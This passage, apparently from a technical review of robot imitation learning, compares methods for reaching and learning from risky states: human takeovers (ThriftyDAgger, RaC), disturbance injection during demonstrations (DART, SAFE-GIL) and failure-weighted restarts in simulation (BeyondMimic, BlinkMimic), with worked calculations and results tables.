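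risk = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q estimates the probability that the current policy will complete the task after taking action a in state s, with later successes counting for less. Like the value function in reachability analysis, Q looks ahead along the current policy's path, but it learns from recorded runs and comes with no guarantee.

The supervisor sets only a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the method chooses both thresholds so that about 1% of the states seen so far exceed each one. The robot takes control back when its action is close to the person's and its risk is below a stricter risk threshold. With only one risk threshold, control could switch back and forth as the risk moved above and below it.

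All the policies in the ring-and-peg experiment started from 30 demonstrations. The table shows how often each final policy succeeded without help, along with the human effort during training, averaged over successful runs.

| Method | Successes in 100 runs | Interventions per run | Human actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24 | none | none |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
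| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, unfamiliarity only | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger, but each interruption lasted much longer. Its policy therefore learned from about twice as many human actions per successful run, which may explain part of its lead. The extra actions don't fully explain it, since the risk-only version also used more human actions than HG-DAgger and did worse. On a real surgical robot routing a cable, where the two methods used similar numbers of human actions, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to mean much.

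The benefit was clearer when one person supervised several robots. Ten participants each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session while also playing a card-matching game. With HG-DAgger, they completed 5.1, even though they watched the robots throughout and had no game to play. The study measured how well the robots worked with human help available, but did not measure how much the robots learned from that help.

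### Taking over too early or too late

Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) write in *Asking for Help* that people told to stop a robot before it fails tend to step in too early or too late. They stop good runs because the robot's movements look odd to them, and they miss some failures because the robot goes from an acceptable state to a dangerous one too quickly.

An early takeover uses human effort on states the policy could have handled. It also ends the run before anyone learns whether and where the policy would have failed.

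A late takeover can make the demonstration useless. In the earlier example, an aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 30 degrees outwards can no longer be saved beyond 8.66 metres from the centreline. It moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second, so it travels another 1.25 metres outwards if the expert needs half a second to react. An expert who notices the danger at 7 metres takes over at 8.25 and can still recover, but one who notices it at 8 metres takes over at 9.25, and the aircraft leaves the runway under their control.

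Even a well-timed takeover usually comes after the first mistake. What the policy learns about that mistake depends on how the method treats the steps before the takeover:

| Method | The expert takes control | Steps that the learner drove |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | At random, with probability β | The expert labels all of them |
| HG-DAgger | When a person judges the state unsafe | The policy does not train on them |
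| SafeDAgger | When a network predicts a large steering error | The policy does not train on them |
| EnsembleDAgger | When the learner's error or variance is too high | The expert labels all of them |
| ThriftyDAgger | When the state is unfamiliar or risky | They train only the risk estimate |

Leaving these steps out saves labelling and is safer than treating the learner's own actions as correct, since some of them caused the trouble. But the training data then shows the policy how to return to safety, not what it should have done at its first mistake. If recovery is unreliable, a team could later have an expert label the few seconds before each takeover. In a simulator, a planning program could provide these labels without the feedback problem that affects people.

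A learned warning can also improve the timing. Zhang and Cho trained a version of SafeDAgger to predict a large steering error one second ahead, to give the expert time to respond. They saw a similar improvement over the rounds.

Gokmen and colleagues instead learn the warning from how past runs ended. They give every state in a recorded run the value

G = γ^d × r,

where r is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, d is the distance to the end of the run, and γ is a number below 1. In the simplest version, d counts time steps. With γ = 0.9, for example, a state one step before a failure gets −0.9, a state ten steps before gets −0.35, and a state thirty steps before gets −0.04. A network learns to predict these values from camera images. When the prediction falls too low, the robot stops and a person can give a new demonstration. The failed runs do not teach the policy which actions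 to take, but the policy and the value estimate share part of a network, so the failures can still improve how it processes images.

The researchers tested this on a mobile robot that opened latched doors with an 85% success rate. Over more than 2,000 real runs, the warning caught 81% of failures, and 86% of its warnings were correct. They give 14% as the lowest share of successful runs that triggered a false warning, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. At those rates, 1,000 runs with 150 failures would produce about 122 correct warnings and 119 false ones, so only about half the warnings would be correct. Either the test set had an unusually high share of failures, or the 14% is the share of warnings that were false.

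### Going back before going on

In HG-DAgger, a person often takes over in an awkward position and tries to complete the task from there. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, argue that this is hard to imitate, because each rescue starts from an unfamiliar state and shows a new movement. Their method applies two rules to every intervention:

1. The person first returns the robot to a familiar earlier state, then completes the current part of the task from there.
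2. The run ends as soon as that part is complete.

The first half of the intervention is a *recovery*, and the second half is a *correction*. For example, a robot arm that has caught a shirt collar on the wrong side of a hanger would first pull the shirt clear (the recovery), then try again (the correction). The second rule excludes data on later parts of the task, where the starting state would depend partly on the robot and partly on the person who just helped it.

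Recovery is worth teaching because it is often easier than the task. A robot hanging a shirt has to get it into one precise position on the hanger, but after a mistake the robot can restart from many positions. Ordinary demonstrations rarely show recovery. Hu and colleagues found it in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

A policy that can recover gets more attempts. As an illustration, suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and each recovery 90% of the time. With up to three attempts, the success rate is

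0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.9)² × 0.6 ≈ 89%.

Without recovery, the policy would have to cut its first-attempt failure rate from 40% to 11% to do as well. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a policy that always mistakes the sleeve for the collar would fail all three times.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated assembly task and on three real tasks with two robot arms: hanging a shirt, sealing an airtight lid and packing a takeaway box. The first policy learned from full demonstrations, and people then intervened over several rounds of training. The method reached higher success rates than collecting additional full demonstrations or HG-DAgger-style corrections, and its results improved faster as data accumulated. The success rate also rose roughly linearly with the number of recoveries the policy performed.

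They report beating the previous best results with a tenth of the data and collection time. For comparison, they cite earlier shirt-hanging policies that succeeded about 75% of the time after more than 5,000 demonstrations. Different equipment and operators can cause part of a gap between research groups, so the comparisons with other ways of collecting data are better evidence for the two rules.

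An earlier system by Wang and colleagues also rewinds the robot, but automatically, by replaying its recorded movement backwards before a person demonstrates the correction. The robot then learns the correction but not how to rewind. In RaC, the person demonstrates both, so the trained policy can rewind without help.

Rewinding also makes late takeovers less of a problem, as long as the mistake is reversible. A robot arm can put down a shirt and start again, but it cannot put spilled sweets back in the bag as easily. An aircraft drifting off a runway cannot return to an earlier position.

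### Learning from failures without a correct answer

All these methods need an expert who can supply the correct action. *Validity Learning on Failures* (Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a driving policy on its failures by checking which actions would have been acceptable.

Their planner generates a fixed set of candidate paths for the next three seconds and gives each a probability. In ordinary imitation learning, training raises the probability of the candidate closest to the expert's path. To collect new data, the researchers run the planner in 12-second scenarios in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements. If the planner fails, they keep every observation from the scenario, including those from before the failure.

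Because the other cars follow a recording, their future positions are known. A program can therefore check whether each candidate would hit something, leave the road, break a traffic rule, get stuck, or be unsafe or uncomfortable. Candidates that pass all the checks are *valid*, and the training loss is

L = −log(sum of the probabilities of all valid candidates).

Suppose the planner gives 50% probability to a path that hits a parked car, 20% to one that leaves the road, and 30% in total to two valid paths. The loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. If the planner had given 95% to valid paths a few seconds earlier, the loss there would be 0.05. Because the loss is small wherever the planner already chose well, the team can keep the whole scenario without locating the mistake. States with no valid candidate cannot contribute, because the total probability of valid paths is zero and its logarithm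 is undefined.

The loss does not distinguish between a good path and a merely acceptable one. The researchers also kept training on expert data so that the planner would not forget what it had learned by imitation. Each step used 64 expert examples and 32 failure examples. They kept collecting new failures from the updated planner, so the data followed the learner's path, as in DAgger.

They tested the planner on 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, where the other vehicles did react to it. In the results below, the planners received exact information about their surroundings. The driving score penalises collisions and other infractions.

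| Training | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60.0 | 48.7% |
| Validity loss on expert data | 60.0 | 49.2% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 74.6 | 60.4% |
| Validity loss on failures | 77.3 | 72.3% |
| The rule-based expert itself | 82.4 | 84.3% |

A camera-based version succeeded in 65.4% of scenarios, versus 33.1% for the best earlier camera-based system in the comparison. In a separate test with replayed traffic, training on failures reduced the share of scenarios with a collision from 29.1% to 15.7%.

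The new loss did almost nothing on expert data (second row of the table), so the gain depended on the states that the planner had reached by itself. The results do not show that those states had to come from failed runs, because the researchers did not train on the same number of observations from the planner's successful runs, which might also have contained useful near misses.

The planner matched the expert's choices less closely once training on failures began, and the match never fully recovered, even as the planner's driving improved. A team that judged the repair by this measure would have rejected it.

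The checks also depend on how well the recording predicts what other traffic will do. Real drivers brake or swerve in response to a car, so a path that looks valid against recorded traffic may not be. Arasteh and colleagues found that long replayed scenarios were a poor guide to performance in reactive traffic, so they cut the recordings into short, overlapping scenarios. The checks also cover only three seconds, so the loss can reward a path that avoids every collision in that time but leaves the car trapped beside roadworks.

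## Pushing the demonstrator towards danger while recording

DAgger and its variants reach risky states by letting an unfinished policy drive, which can damage the system and tire the expert. Disturbing the system while the expert stays in control is another way to reach those states. An expert who taxies an aircraft well stays near the centreline and never shows how to return from the runway's edge. If a disturbance keeps pushing the aircraft off course, the expert has to correct it, and the recording includes those corrections. Safety analysis can determine the direction of the push, so it can shape the training data before any policy is trained.

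Theory gives a reason to disturb the expert as well as record more demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, as steering does, a learner's errors can grow exponentially over a run. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 117 times as large after 50 steps. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) build on an earlier proof that, on some systems, no algorithm can avoid this growth by learning only from undisturbed demonstrations. They prove that adding noise to some of the expert's runs can prevent it if the system responds smoothly and the expert can recover from small pushes.

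### Noise that imitates the learner's mistakes

DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) adds random noise to the expert's actions. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, argue that the noise should resemble the errors of the finished policy, so that the expert visits roughly the states the policy will visit. Those errors are unknown until the data exists, so the method alternates between recording and training:

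1. The expert gives some demonstrations, and the team trains a policy on them.
2. The team compares the policy's actions with the expert's on held-out demonstrations.
3. It fits the noise to the differences.
4. The expert gives more demonstrations with this noise added, and the team retrains on all the data.

In step 3, let e be the difference between the two actions at a recorded state, written as a column of numbers. The fitted noise is Gaussian with covariance

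Σ̂ = average of e eᵀ over the recorded steps.

If the policy's typical error is 0.2 in steering and 0.1 in speed, the noise is typically that large as well. If the policy tends to turn too far right when it goes too fast, the noise tends to combine those two errors. The team can scale up the noise covariance Σ̂, because a policy usually makes larger errors on its own runs than on the expert's.

Laskey and colleagues first tested DART on four simulated walking robots, with a trained network as the expert. DART matched DAgger on all four. On the humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's score during recording by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran to collect data scored over 80% below the expert.

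Four people then taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Policies trained without noise succeeded in 49% of tests. Policies trained with DART succeeded in 79% when the noise had three times the measured variance, and in 72% when it had six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the larger noise was too much for the people to handle.

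People probably find this easier than labelling for DAgger, because the robot still responds to their commands. But DART's noise doesn't depend on where the danger is. On a runway, a random push sends the aircraft towards the centreline as often as towards the edge.

### Choosing the most dangerous push

SAFE-GIL (Safety Guided Imitation Learning) always pushes towards the failure set. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, execute

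π*(x) + d(x),

where π*(x) is the expert's action in state x and d(x) is the disturbance. They choose d to lower the value function V as fast as possible. As before, V measures the closest approach to the failure set, here with the control and the disturbance as opponents.

The choice is simple for dynamics that are linear in the control:

ẋ = a(x) + B(x)(u + d).

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes, a(x) is the motion that happens without any control, and B(x) describes how the control u affects each part of the state. V then changes at the rate

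∇V · a(x) + ∇V · B(x)u + ∇V · B(x)d.

Only the last term depends on d. If each component of d must lie between −d̄ and d̄, the term is smallest when every component has its full size and the opposite sign to its coefficient:

dᵢ = −d̄ × sign of (∇V · B(x))ᵢ.

For a vehicle that only steers, the direction of the disturbance depends only on whether turning right raises or lowers V. If an aircraft on the right half of the runway is already pointing outwards, turning further right lowers V, so the disturbance steers it right. Where turning has no effect on V, such as far from any obstacle, neither direction is more dangerous.

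The training label is the expert's action before the disturbance is added. Suppose the expert commands a left turn of 0.3 radians per second and the disturbance is 0.2 to the right. The aircraft turns left at 0.1, but the recording stores 0.3. If it stored 0.1, the policy would learn to correct too weakly. The disturbance therefore affects which states appear in the data, but not their labels.

At every step, the method draws the bound d̄ at random between 0 and a maximum, d̄_max, because constantly pushing at full strength would take the system too close to failure. Varying the strength also produces more diverse demonstrations, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how large the policy's errors will be. To avoid solving for V again for each new bound, Ciftci and colleagues treat d̄ as an extra state variable that never changes, and solve once for the whole range.

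### SAFE-GIL on the ground and in the air

Ciftci and colleagues compared SAFE-GIL with plain imitation at equal numbers of demonstrations, so extra data does not explain the gains.

In a simulated task, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, with a planning program as the expert. The robot collided much less often when trained with SAFE-GIL than with plain imitation, especially when there were few demonstrations. With SAFE-GIL and d̄_max set to 60% of the robot's maximum turn rate, it collided in 7% of runs. Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not improve safety. With DAgger and disturbed expert runs together, the robot was safer than with DAgger alone and completed the task more efficiently than with SAFE-GIL alone.

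The team also used the taxiing problem, with the same speed and runway width as before. The expert steered using the aircraft's true position, while the policy learned to steer from images from the wing camera. The disturbance calculation also needs the true position, but only during recording. The aircraft left the runway much less often with the policy trained by SAFE-GIL than with one trained by plain imitation.

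This task also shows why a team might prefer better training data to a *safety filter*, which overrides the policy when the system nears failure. A filter using the true position kept the aircraft with the plainly trained policy on the runway, but the policy had not learned to recover and did not steer the aircraft back to the centreline. A filter that estimated position from images helped only slightly, even with 10,000 extra training images, because it intervened too late and too weakly. Adding the true-position filter to a SAFE-GIL policy reduced failures further.

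For a hardware test, a person flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor with a game controller and recorded five demonstrations on two obstacle layouts. The team then flew each trained policy five times on each of four layouts, two of them new. Plain imitation crashed in 11 of the 20 flights and SAFE-GIL in none. Zero crashes in 20 flights would still be fairly likely with a true crash rate of 10%, but the difference between the methods is too large to be chance. The test did not include a comparison with random noise, so it does not show how much the direction of the pushes mattered.

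SAFE-GIL computed the disturbance from a crude quadrotor model that assumed the aircraft could tilt instantly. A safety filter built on the same model still allowed crashes in 40% of flights on one layout, because the real aircraft responded with a delay. Such errors affect SAFE-GIL less, because a slightly wrong disturbance still produces a useful demonstration.

### Finding the push by simulation

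SAFE-GIL needs equations of motion and a value function, which is hard to compute for systems with many state variables and must be recomputed for each new obstacle layout. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, avoid these problems with MPC-SafeGIL, which needs only a simulator. In *model predictive control* (MPC), a controller simulates possible futures, takes the first step of a good one and then plans again.

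The method first turns the contest between control and disturbance into a simpler problem. Let w = u + d be the total input. If the control can be as large as ū and the disturbance as large as d̄, an opposing disturbance always cancels d̄ of the control. For dynamics linear in the control, finding the best control against the worst disturbance is therefore the same as finding the best w with

|w| ≤ ū − d̄.

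At each step of a demonstration, the method samples several hundred random sequences of inputs within this limit. It simulates each sequence, scores it by its closest approach to an obstacle, and averages the safest few. If the first input of this average is a left turn, the disturbance pushes right at full strength, and vice versa. The label is again the expert's undisturbed action.

Qiu and colleagues checked this shortcut on a steering problem that can be solved exactly on a grid. Over 100,000 random states, the mean squared difference between the sampled and exact disturbances was 0.19, which they call low. But the disturbance was always 0.5 radians per second to the left or right, so the squared difference is 1 when the directions disagree and 0 when they agree. If the team measured the difference in those units, the two disturbances pushed in opposite directions in about 19% of states.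 The sampled disturbance is then usually dangerous, but not reliably the worst possible.

The first full test used a simulated four-legged robot that walked around obstacles using a laser scanner. Its policy received 92 numbers at each step, and the training layouts were random, so SAFE-GIL was impractical. After 80 demonstrations, MPC-SafeGIL's collision rate in an unseen layout was about 25%, well below that of plain imitation. Adding Gaussian or uniform noise improved neither safety nor the rate of reaching the goal. DART helped somewhat, and MPC-SafeGIL did best on both measures. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, GAIL, an imitation method that rewards behaviour resembling the expert's, collided about as rarely as MPC-SafeGIL but often circled the obstacles without reaching the goal, which is why both measures matter.

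Random noise did help in the second test, which used a simulated racing car. At high speed, even a small random push takes the car to noticeably different states. The table shows how far the cars drove on a track that was not in any policy's training data.

| Training data | Average distance before a crash or the end of the lap |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed demonstrations | 25.6 m |
| Uniform noise | 42.9 m |
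| Gaussian noise | 49.0 m |
| MPC-SafeGIL | 68.2 m |

DAgger did worse than plain imitation on the training track. The expert was a simple program that steers towards the next point on a planned route, and its output was poor when DAgger queried it about states far from that route. An expert that is disturbed during recording stays closer to states it can handle.

For the third test, the team collected demonstrations in simulation and then flew a real Crazyflie. In simulation, MPC-SafeGIL crossed the obstacle field in 73% of 100 runs and plain imitation in 41%. On the real aircraft, MPC-SafeGIL succeeded in 9 of 12 flights and plain imitation in 3 of 12. Plain imitation backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when there was a clear gap ahead. The undisturbed demonstrations contained hardly any backward flight, so they did not show how to resume the task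 afterwards.

### How hard to push

Both teams varied the maximum disturbance, shown in this table as a percentage of the largest control the system can apply. A failure in this table is a collision or leaving the runway.

| System | Maximum disturbance | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, SAFE-GIL | 20% | 19% |
| | 40% | 11% |
| | 60% | 7% |
| Taxiing aircraft, SAFE-GIL | 10% | 66% |
| | 30% | 63% |
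| | 50% | 11% |
| Four-legged robot, MPC-SafeGIL | 30% | 37% |
| | 50% | 34% |
| | 70% | 19% |

The failure rate falls every time the disturbance grows. Both teams warn that this cannot continue, because a large enough push takes the system into states from which the expert cannot recover, and the demonstrations get worse. Qiu and colleagues add that this eventually harms the policy. Neither team gives figures for a disturbance large enough to harm the policy, so these experiments show only that the harm had not outweighed the benefit when the disturbance reached 50 to 70%.

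The limit |w| ≤ ū − d̄ helps to estimate where the harm begins. The aircraft in the earlier example can turn at 0.5 radians per second and points 30 degrees outwards. Without a disturbance, it is unrecoverable beyond 8.66 metres from the centreline. A constant opposing disturbance of 40% reduces the turn rate to 0.3 radians per second and moves this boundary in to 7.77 metres. The boundary is at 6.65 metres for a 60% disturbance and 3.30 metres for 80%. An expert at 7 metres therefore could not recover the aircraft under a constant 60% disturbance, but could if the disturbance stopped. SAFE-GIL's random bounds average half the maximum, so a maximum of 60% is usually less severe than this calculation suggests.

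Ciftci and colleagues report that disturbances of 20 to 30% gave the best balance between safety and performance. This is hard to reconcile with the aircraft results, where the aircraft still left the runway in 63% of runs at a maximum disturbance of 30%. The range would fit the aircraft results better if it refers to the average disturbance, since a maximum of 50% averages 25%. Either way, the sudden improvement between maximums of 30 and 50% suggests that several sizes should be tested on each new system. Ciftci and colleagues propose estimating the right size from the policy's actual errors as future work.

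### Risk during recording

Disturbing a real machine can injure people or break equipment. The safest option is to record in simulation, as Qiu and colleagues did for their quadrotor. Ciftci and colleagues disturbed a small real aircraft with a person at the controls, but they don't report how many recordings ended in a crash. They acknowledge that strong disturbances are hard for an expert to counter, and suggest a safety filter that would take over during recording if the expert could not recover. Neither team tested such a filter for this purpose.

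A person can also create the disturbance, without a model or a simulator. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had one person operate a robot arm while another moved a piece of fruit just before the gripper reached it, or changed the instruction halfway through. The operator had to re-aim or switch targets, and the recording included these corrections. Moving fruit is much less dangerous than pushing an aircraft towards an obstacle.

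Huang and colleagues compared 80 disturbed recordings with 120 ordinary ones. The two sets contained about the same number of camera frames and took about the same total time. At the most difficult table height, the policy trained on disturbed recordings had an average success rate of 72%, compared with 13% for the policy trained on ordinary ones. But the disturbed recordings included several table heights, while the ordinary ones had only one. Some of the gain at an unusual height must come from this wider range of heights, and the comparison does not show how much.

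### Data skewed away from normal operation

Time spent recovering near obstacles leaves less time for demonstrating ordinary driving. SAFE-GIL's results show some loss of performance. As the maximum disturbance rose from 20 to 60%, the wheeled robot's average penalty per safe run, which combines distance to the goal, collisions and control effort, rose by 6%. The taxiing aircraft's typical distance from the centreline rose from about 3.1 metres at the smallest disturbance to 3.8 metres at the largest.

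These averages leave out failed runs, so they may overstate the loss. If a policy survives a start close to the edge of the runway, the poor run worsens its average, but if it leaves the runway from the same start, the run is not counted. On the four-legged robot, where the success rate counts every run, MPC-SafeGIL improved both safety and task performance.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping some undisturbed demonstrations, and their method records a fixed share of runs without noise. They prove that noise can hide differences between experts that a single undisturbed run would reveal. If an expert's usual path is narrow and every recording is pushed off it, the learner never sees exactly what the expert does on that path. SAFE-GIL disturbs every run, although some of its random pushes are close to zero. Neither SAFE-GIL nor MPC-SafeGIL tested mixing in undisturbed runs.

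Noise can also make the expert's intention harder to infer. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a 2026 study, the scripted expert's actions depended on its earlier actions as well as the current state. The expert could therefore act differently in the same state, and the noise obscured the clues to which action it would take. Adding noise improved the trained policy only in some settings.

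### Worst-case pushes and real mistakes

A policy is not trained to steer towards the nearest obstacle, so its mistakes may look nothing like the disturbance. In that case, some of the recovery demonstrations will cover states the policy would never reach. Neither SAFE-GIL nor MPC-SafeGIL compared the disturbance with the trained policy's errors. Their evidence is indirect, since worst-case pushes led to fewer collisions than DART's noise, which does imitate the learner's errors.

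Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found that plain random noise of a suitable size did about as well as or better than DART and DAgger on two simulated walking robots. Their theory suggests that this is because a random push has its largest effect in the directions in which the system amplifies errors, so the demonstrations automatically cover those directions most. Laskey and colleagues had earlier found that noise with a random shape could match DART if its overall size was right, but that much larger or smaller noise led to far worse policies.

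The measure of success probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the policy reproduced the expert's performance, while the SAFE-GIL and MPC-SafeGIL experiments counted collisions. A small random push is enough to teach a walking robot to regain its balance, because it can lose its balance at any moment. But a car in the middle of a wide road would need many random pushes in the same direction before the expert had to show how to avoid the kerb.

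A follow-up involving two of SAFE-GIL's researchers brings the disturbance closer to the learner. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, first train a policy and keep it fixed. A second network then learns, by reinforcement learning, which small changes to that policy's actions make the task fail. The limit on each change was 0.005 or 0.2, depending on the task, on a scale where actions run from −1 to 1. With Q(s, a) estimating how likely the task is to fail after action a in state s, each demonstrated state gets the score

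criticality = Q(s, expert's action + worst small change) − Q(s, expert's action).

In a hammering task, the score was highest just before the robot grasped the hammer, when a slight misalignment would make it drop the hammer later. Measures based on the distance to the object or the size of the action did not single out this moment.

The team used the scores to give critical states more weight in training, without collecting new demonstrations. Average success over four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape, with 25 test runs for each policy. Learning the scores took 50 and 150 disturbed runs on the real robot.

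Giving existing demonstrations extra weight cannot teach the policy a recovery that nobody demonstrated. On a peg-insertion task, where the policy was already accurate in the critical states, reweighting did not improve success (25%, compared with 26% before). *Where Small Mistakes Matter* therefore proposes collecting new data near the highest-scoring states, which would combine its learner-specific scores with SAFE-GIL's disturbed recordings. Other researchers are trying to avoid extra recording. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes a method that learns which observations and actions occur together in the existing demonstrations and generates new pairs from them. Like reweighting, however, this method can draw only on the original demonstrations.

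## Recreating the situation before the failure

A disturbance pushes the system towards danger from wherever the expert is, whereas a simulator can start the system in a chosen state. If a simulated robot falls 95 seconds into a three-minute routine, the next runs can start at 90 seconds. The robot can then attempt the difficult part 19 times in the 95 seconds it would take to reach the fall once from the beginning.

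Most methods that recreate the situation before a failure use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to supply the correct action. The policy has to find it by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward, so it needs many attempts in the states where the choice of action matters.

### Choosing where practice begins

A *restart distribution* gives the probability that a training run begins in each state. It can differ from the distribution of starting states in service. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that a well-chosen restart distribution can improve performance even from the starting states in service. But they gave no practical procedure for choosing one, as Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*.

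Florensa and colleagues worked on tasks such as sliding a ring onto a peg with a robot arm, where the only reward is for finishing. A policy that starts far from the peg may never finish by chance, so it never receives a reward to learn from. Their *reverse curriculum* starts beside the goal and moves back as the policy improves:

1. Place the robot in a state where the task is complete.
2. Take short sequences of random actions from there, and record the states they reach as possible starts.
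3. Train the policy from these starts and estimate R(s), the probability of success from each start s.
4. Keep the starts where R_min < R(s) < R_max.
5. Find new starts near the ones kept, add some older ones so that the policy does not forget them, and train again.

With limits of 10% and 90%, for example, step 4 drops starts from which the policy almost never receives a reward and starts it has already mastered. The basic idea is older, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) names "learning from easy missions", by Asada and colleagues, as one of the earliest examples.

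The reverse curriculum assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to the starting states and back. That is reasonable for placing a ring on a peg, but random steering will not take an aircraft backwards from the grass to the runway. Methods that work from failures therefore take their starting states from recorded runs or a reference motion.

Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, restarted runs from states that the policy had visited before. In one version, they favoured states where the policy's value estimate had been most wrong. If v(s) is the reward expected from state s onwards, r the reward for the next step, s′ the state that follows and γ a discount on later rewards, the error is

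δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s),

and the probability of restarting from s is proportional to (|δ| + ε)^0.4, where ε is a small constant. The exponent makes the preference mild, so a state with an error 32 times as large is only about four times as likely to be chosen.

Only 10% of the simulated steps came from restarts. In tasks with rewards at every step, restarted runs lasted at most 10 steps and ordinary runs up to 1,000. If every run reaches its limit, 100,000 steps contain 90 ordinary runs and 1,000 restarted ones, so even a small share of the steps covers many starting points. Restarts improved learning in all four tasks, most in the two where good behaviour was hard to discover.

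Extra practice in some states can make a network worse in others, so Tavakoli and colleagues kept the original starts in the mixture. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that a biased set of generated starts can make the policy overfit. But broad coverage can help. In an experiment in *Position* (2024), restarts improved the policy over a larger part of the state space than ordinary starts did, much as uniformly chosen starts would.

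### Passing a failure's weight backwards

In humanoid motion tracking, a robot has to reproduce a recorded human movement, such as a dance. Restarts suit this task because the recording provides a starting posture for every moment. Some seconds of the dance are much harder than others, so if restart points are chosen uniformly, the robot mostly practices easy steps.

Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, divide the recording into one-second bins and keep a failure rate r̄ for each, averaged over time so that one unlucky batch doesn't change it too suddenly. The robot's mistake usually comes shortly before the run ends, so they pass some of each bin's failure rate to the bins before it:

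weight of bin s = r̄_s + γ r̄_(s+1) + γ² r̄_(s+2) + … + γ^(K−1) r̄_(s+K−1).

Here γ is the decay, a number below 1, and K is the number of bins in the sum. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability p_s. A final step mixes in a uniform distribution over all S bins, which keeps some practice on the easy parts:

p′_s = λ/S + (1 − λ)p_s.

Suppose the robot has failed once, in bin 30 of a 180-second recording, with γ = 0.8. The values K = 5 and λ = 0.1 are chosen here for illustration.

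| Bin | Weight relative to bin 30 | p_s | p′_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.41 | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| 27 | 0.51 | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| 28 | 0.64 | 19.0% | 17.2% |
| 29 | 0.80 | 23.8% | 21.5% |
| 30 | 1.00 | 29.7% | 26.8% |
| Each other bin | 0 | 0% | 0.06% |

Under uniform restarts, every bin would get 0.56% of them. When only one bin fails, its failure rate cancels out, so a movement that fails 1% of the time gets as much practice as one that always fails.

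The bin with the failure gets the most restarts. Each run starts from the posture in the recording, with small random changes, rather than halfway through the robot's fall, so a start in bin 30 is usually a good position. However, these starts leave out the errors the robot had built up by the time it failed.

Liao and colleagues compared this rule with uniform restarts by counting the training iterations until the robot could complete the whole motion in a different simulator. A footballer's goal celebration took 1,500 iterations with the rule and 3,000 with uniform restarts. Three long recordings took 8,000 to 10,000 iterations with the rule. With uniform restarts, the robot still could not complete them after 30,000 iterations, because it failed at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance. The experiment tests the whole rule at once, so it doesn't show how much the backward weighting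 adds beyond restarting more often in bins with failures.

### One movement that kept failing

*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) examined what happens when failure-weighted restarts miss the failures that matter. A single policy had to learn 40 motion recordings, about two and a half hours in total, on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The policy practised mainly inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot will move. Each practice run started from a state the simulated robots had recently visited and lasted 32 predicted steps, or 0.64 seconds.

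The average score became good quickly, but a few recordings kept failing. Most of these late failures came from one movement, a roll on the floor followed by standing up. Chen tried four repairs:

- correcting the recording itself
- running 10% of training episodes under the conditions used for testing
- holding the policy close to an average of its earlier versions, which cut its drift by about 80%
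- adding data from the physics simulator at the failure points to the world model.

None of them reduced the failures. The added data made the world model more accurate at those points, but the policy did not improve there, and one of the paper's summaries lists the policy as worse.

Chen then trained a policy on the difficult recording alone. The policy failed in all 16 test runs up to iteration 1,000 and in none of 128 from iteration 1,250 onwards, so the movement could be learned. In the 40-recording mixture, however, only 0.6 to 1.5% of restarts had fallen in the ten seconds before the hard spot. When Chen forced 10% of restarts into that window, the policy failed in none of 256 test runs across six checkpoints between iterations 1,750 and 3,000. Without the forced restarts, it failed in 19% of runs at iteration 2,500, 3.9% at 2,750 and 2.3% at 3,000.

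Each condition had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could account for part of this. Failures were also declining without the forced restarts, so the restarts may have sped up the repair more than they made it possible. The experiment doesn't cleanly compare data from the failure with data from before it, because the simulator data from the failure points was used to train the world model, while the forced restarts changed what the policy practised.

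A difficult window's share of practice can be smaller than its share of restarts. In one run Chen analyzed, once training had settled, such a window received 15.6% of restarts but made up only 10.3% of the states the robots visited, mostly because the robots soon moved past it. It supplied 9.0% of the starting states for practice in the world model. At that ratio, getting 10% of the practice to start in the window would require about 17% of the restarts.

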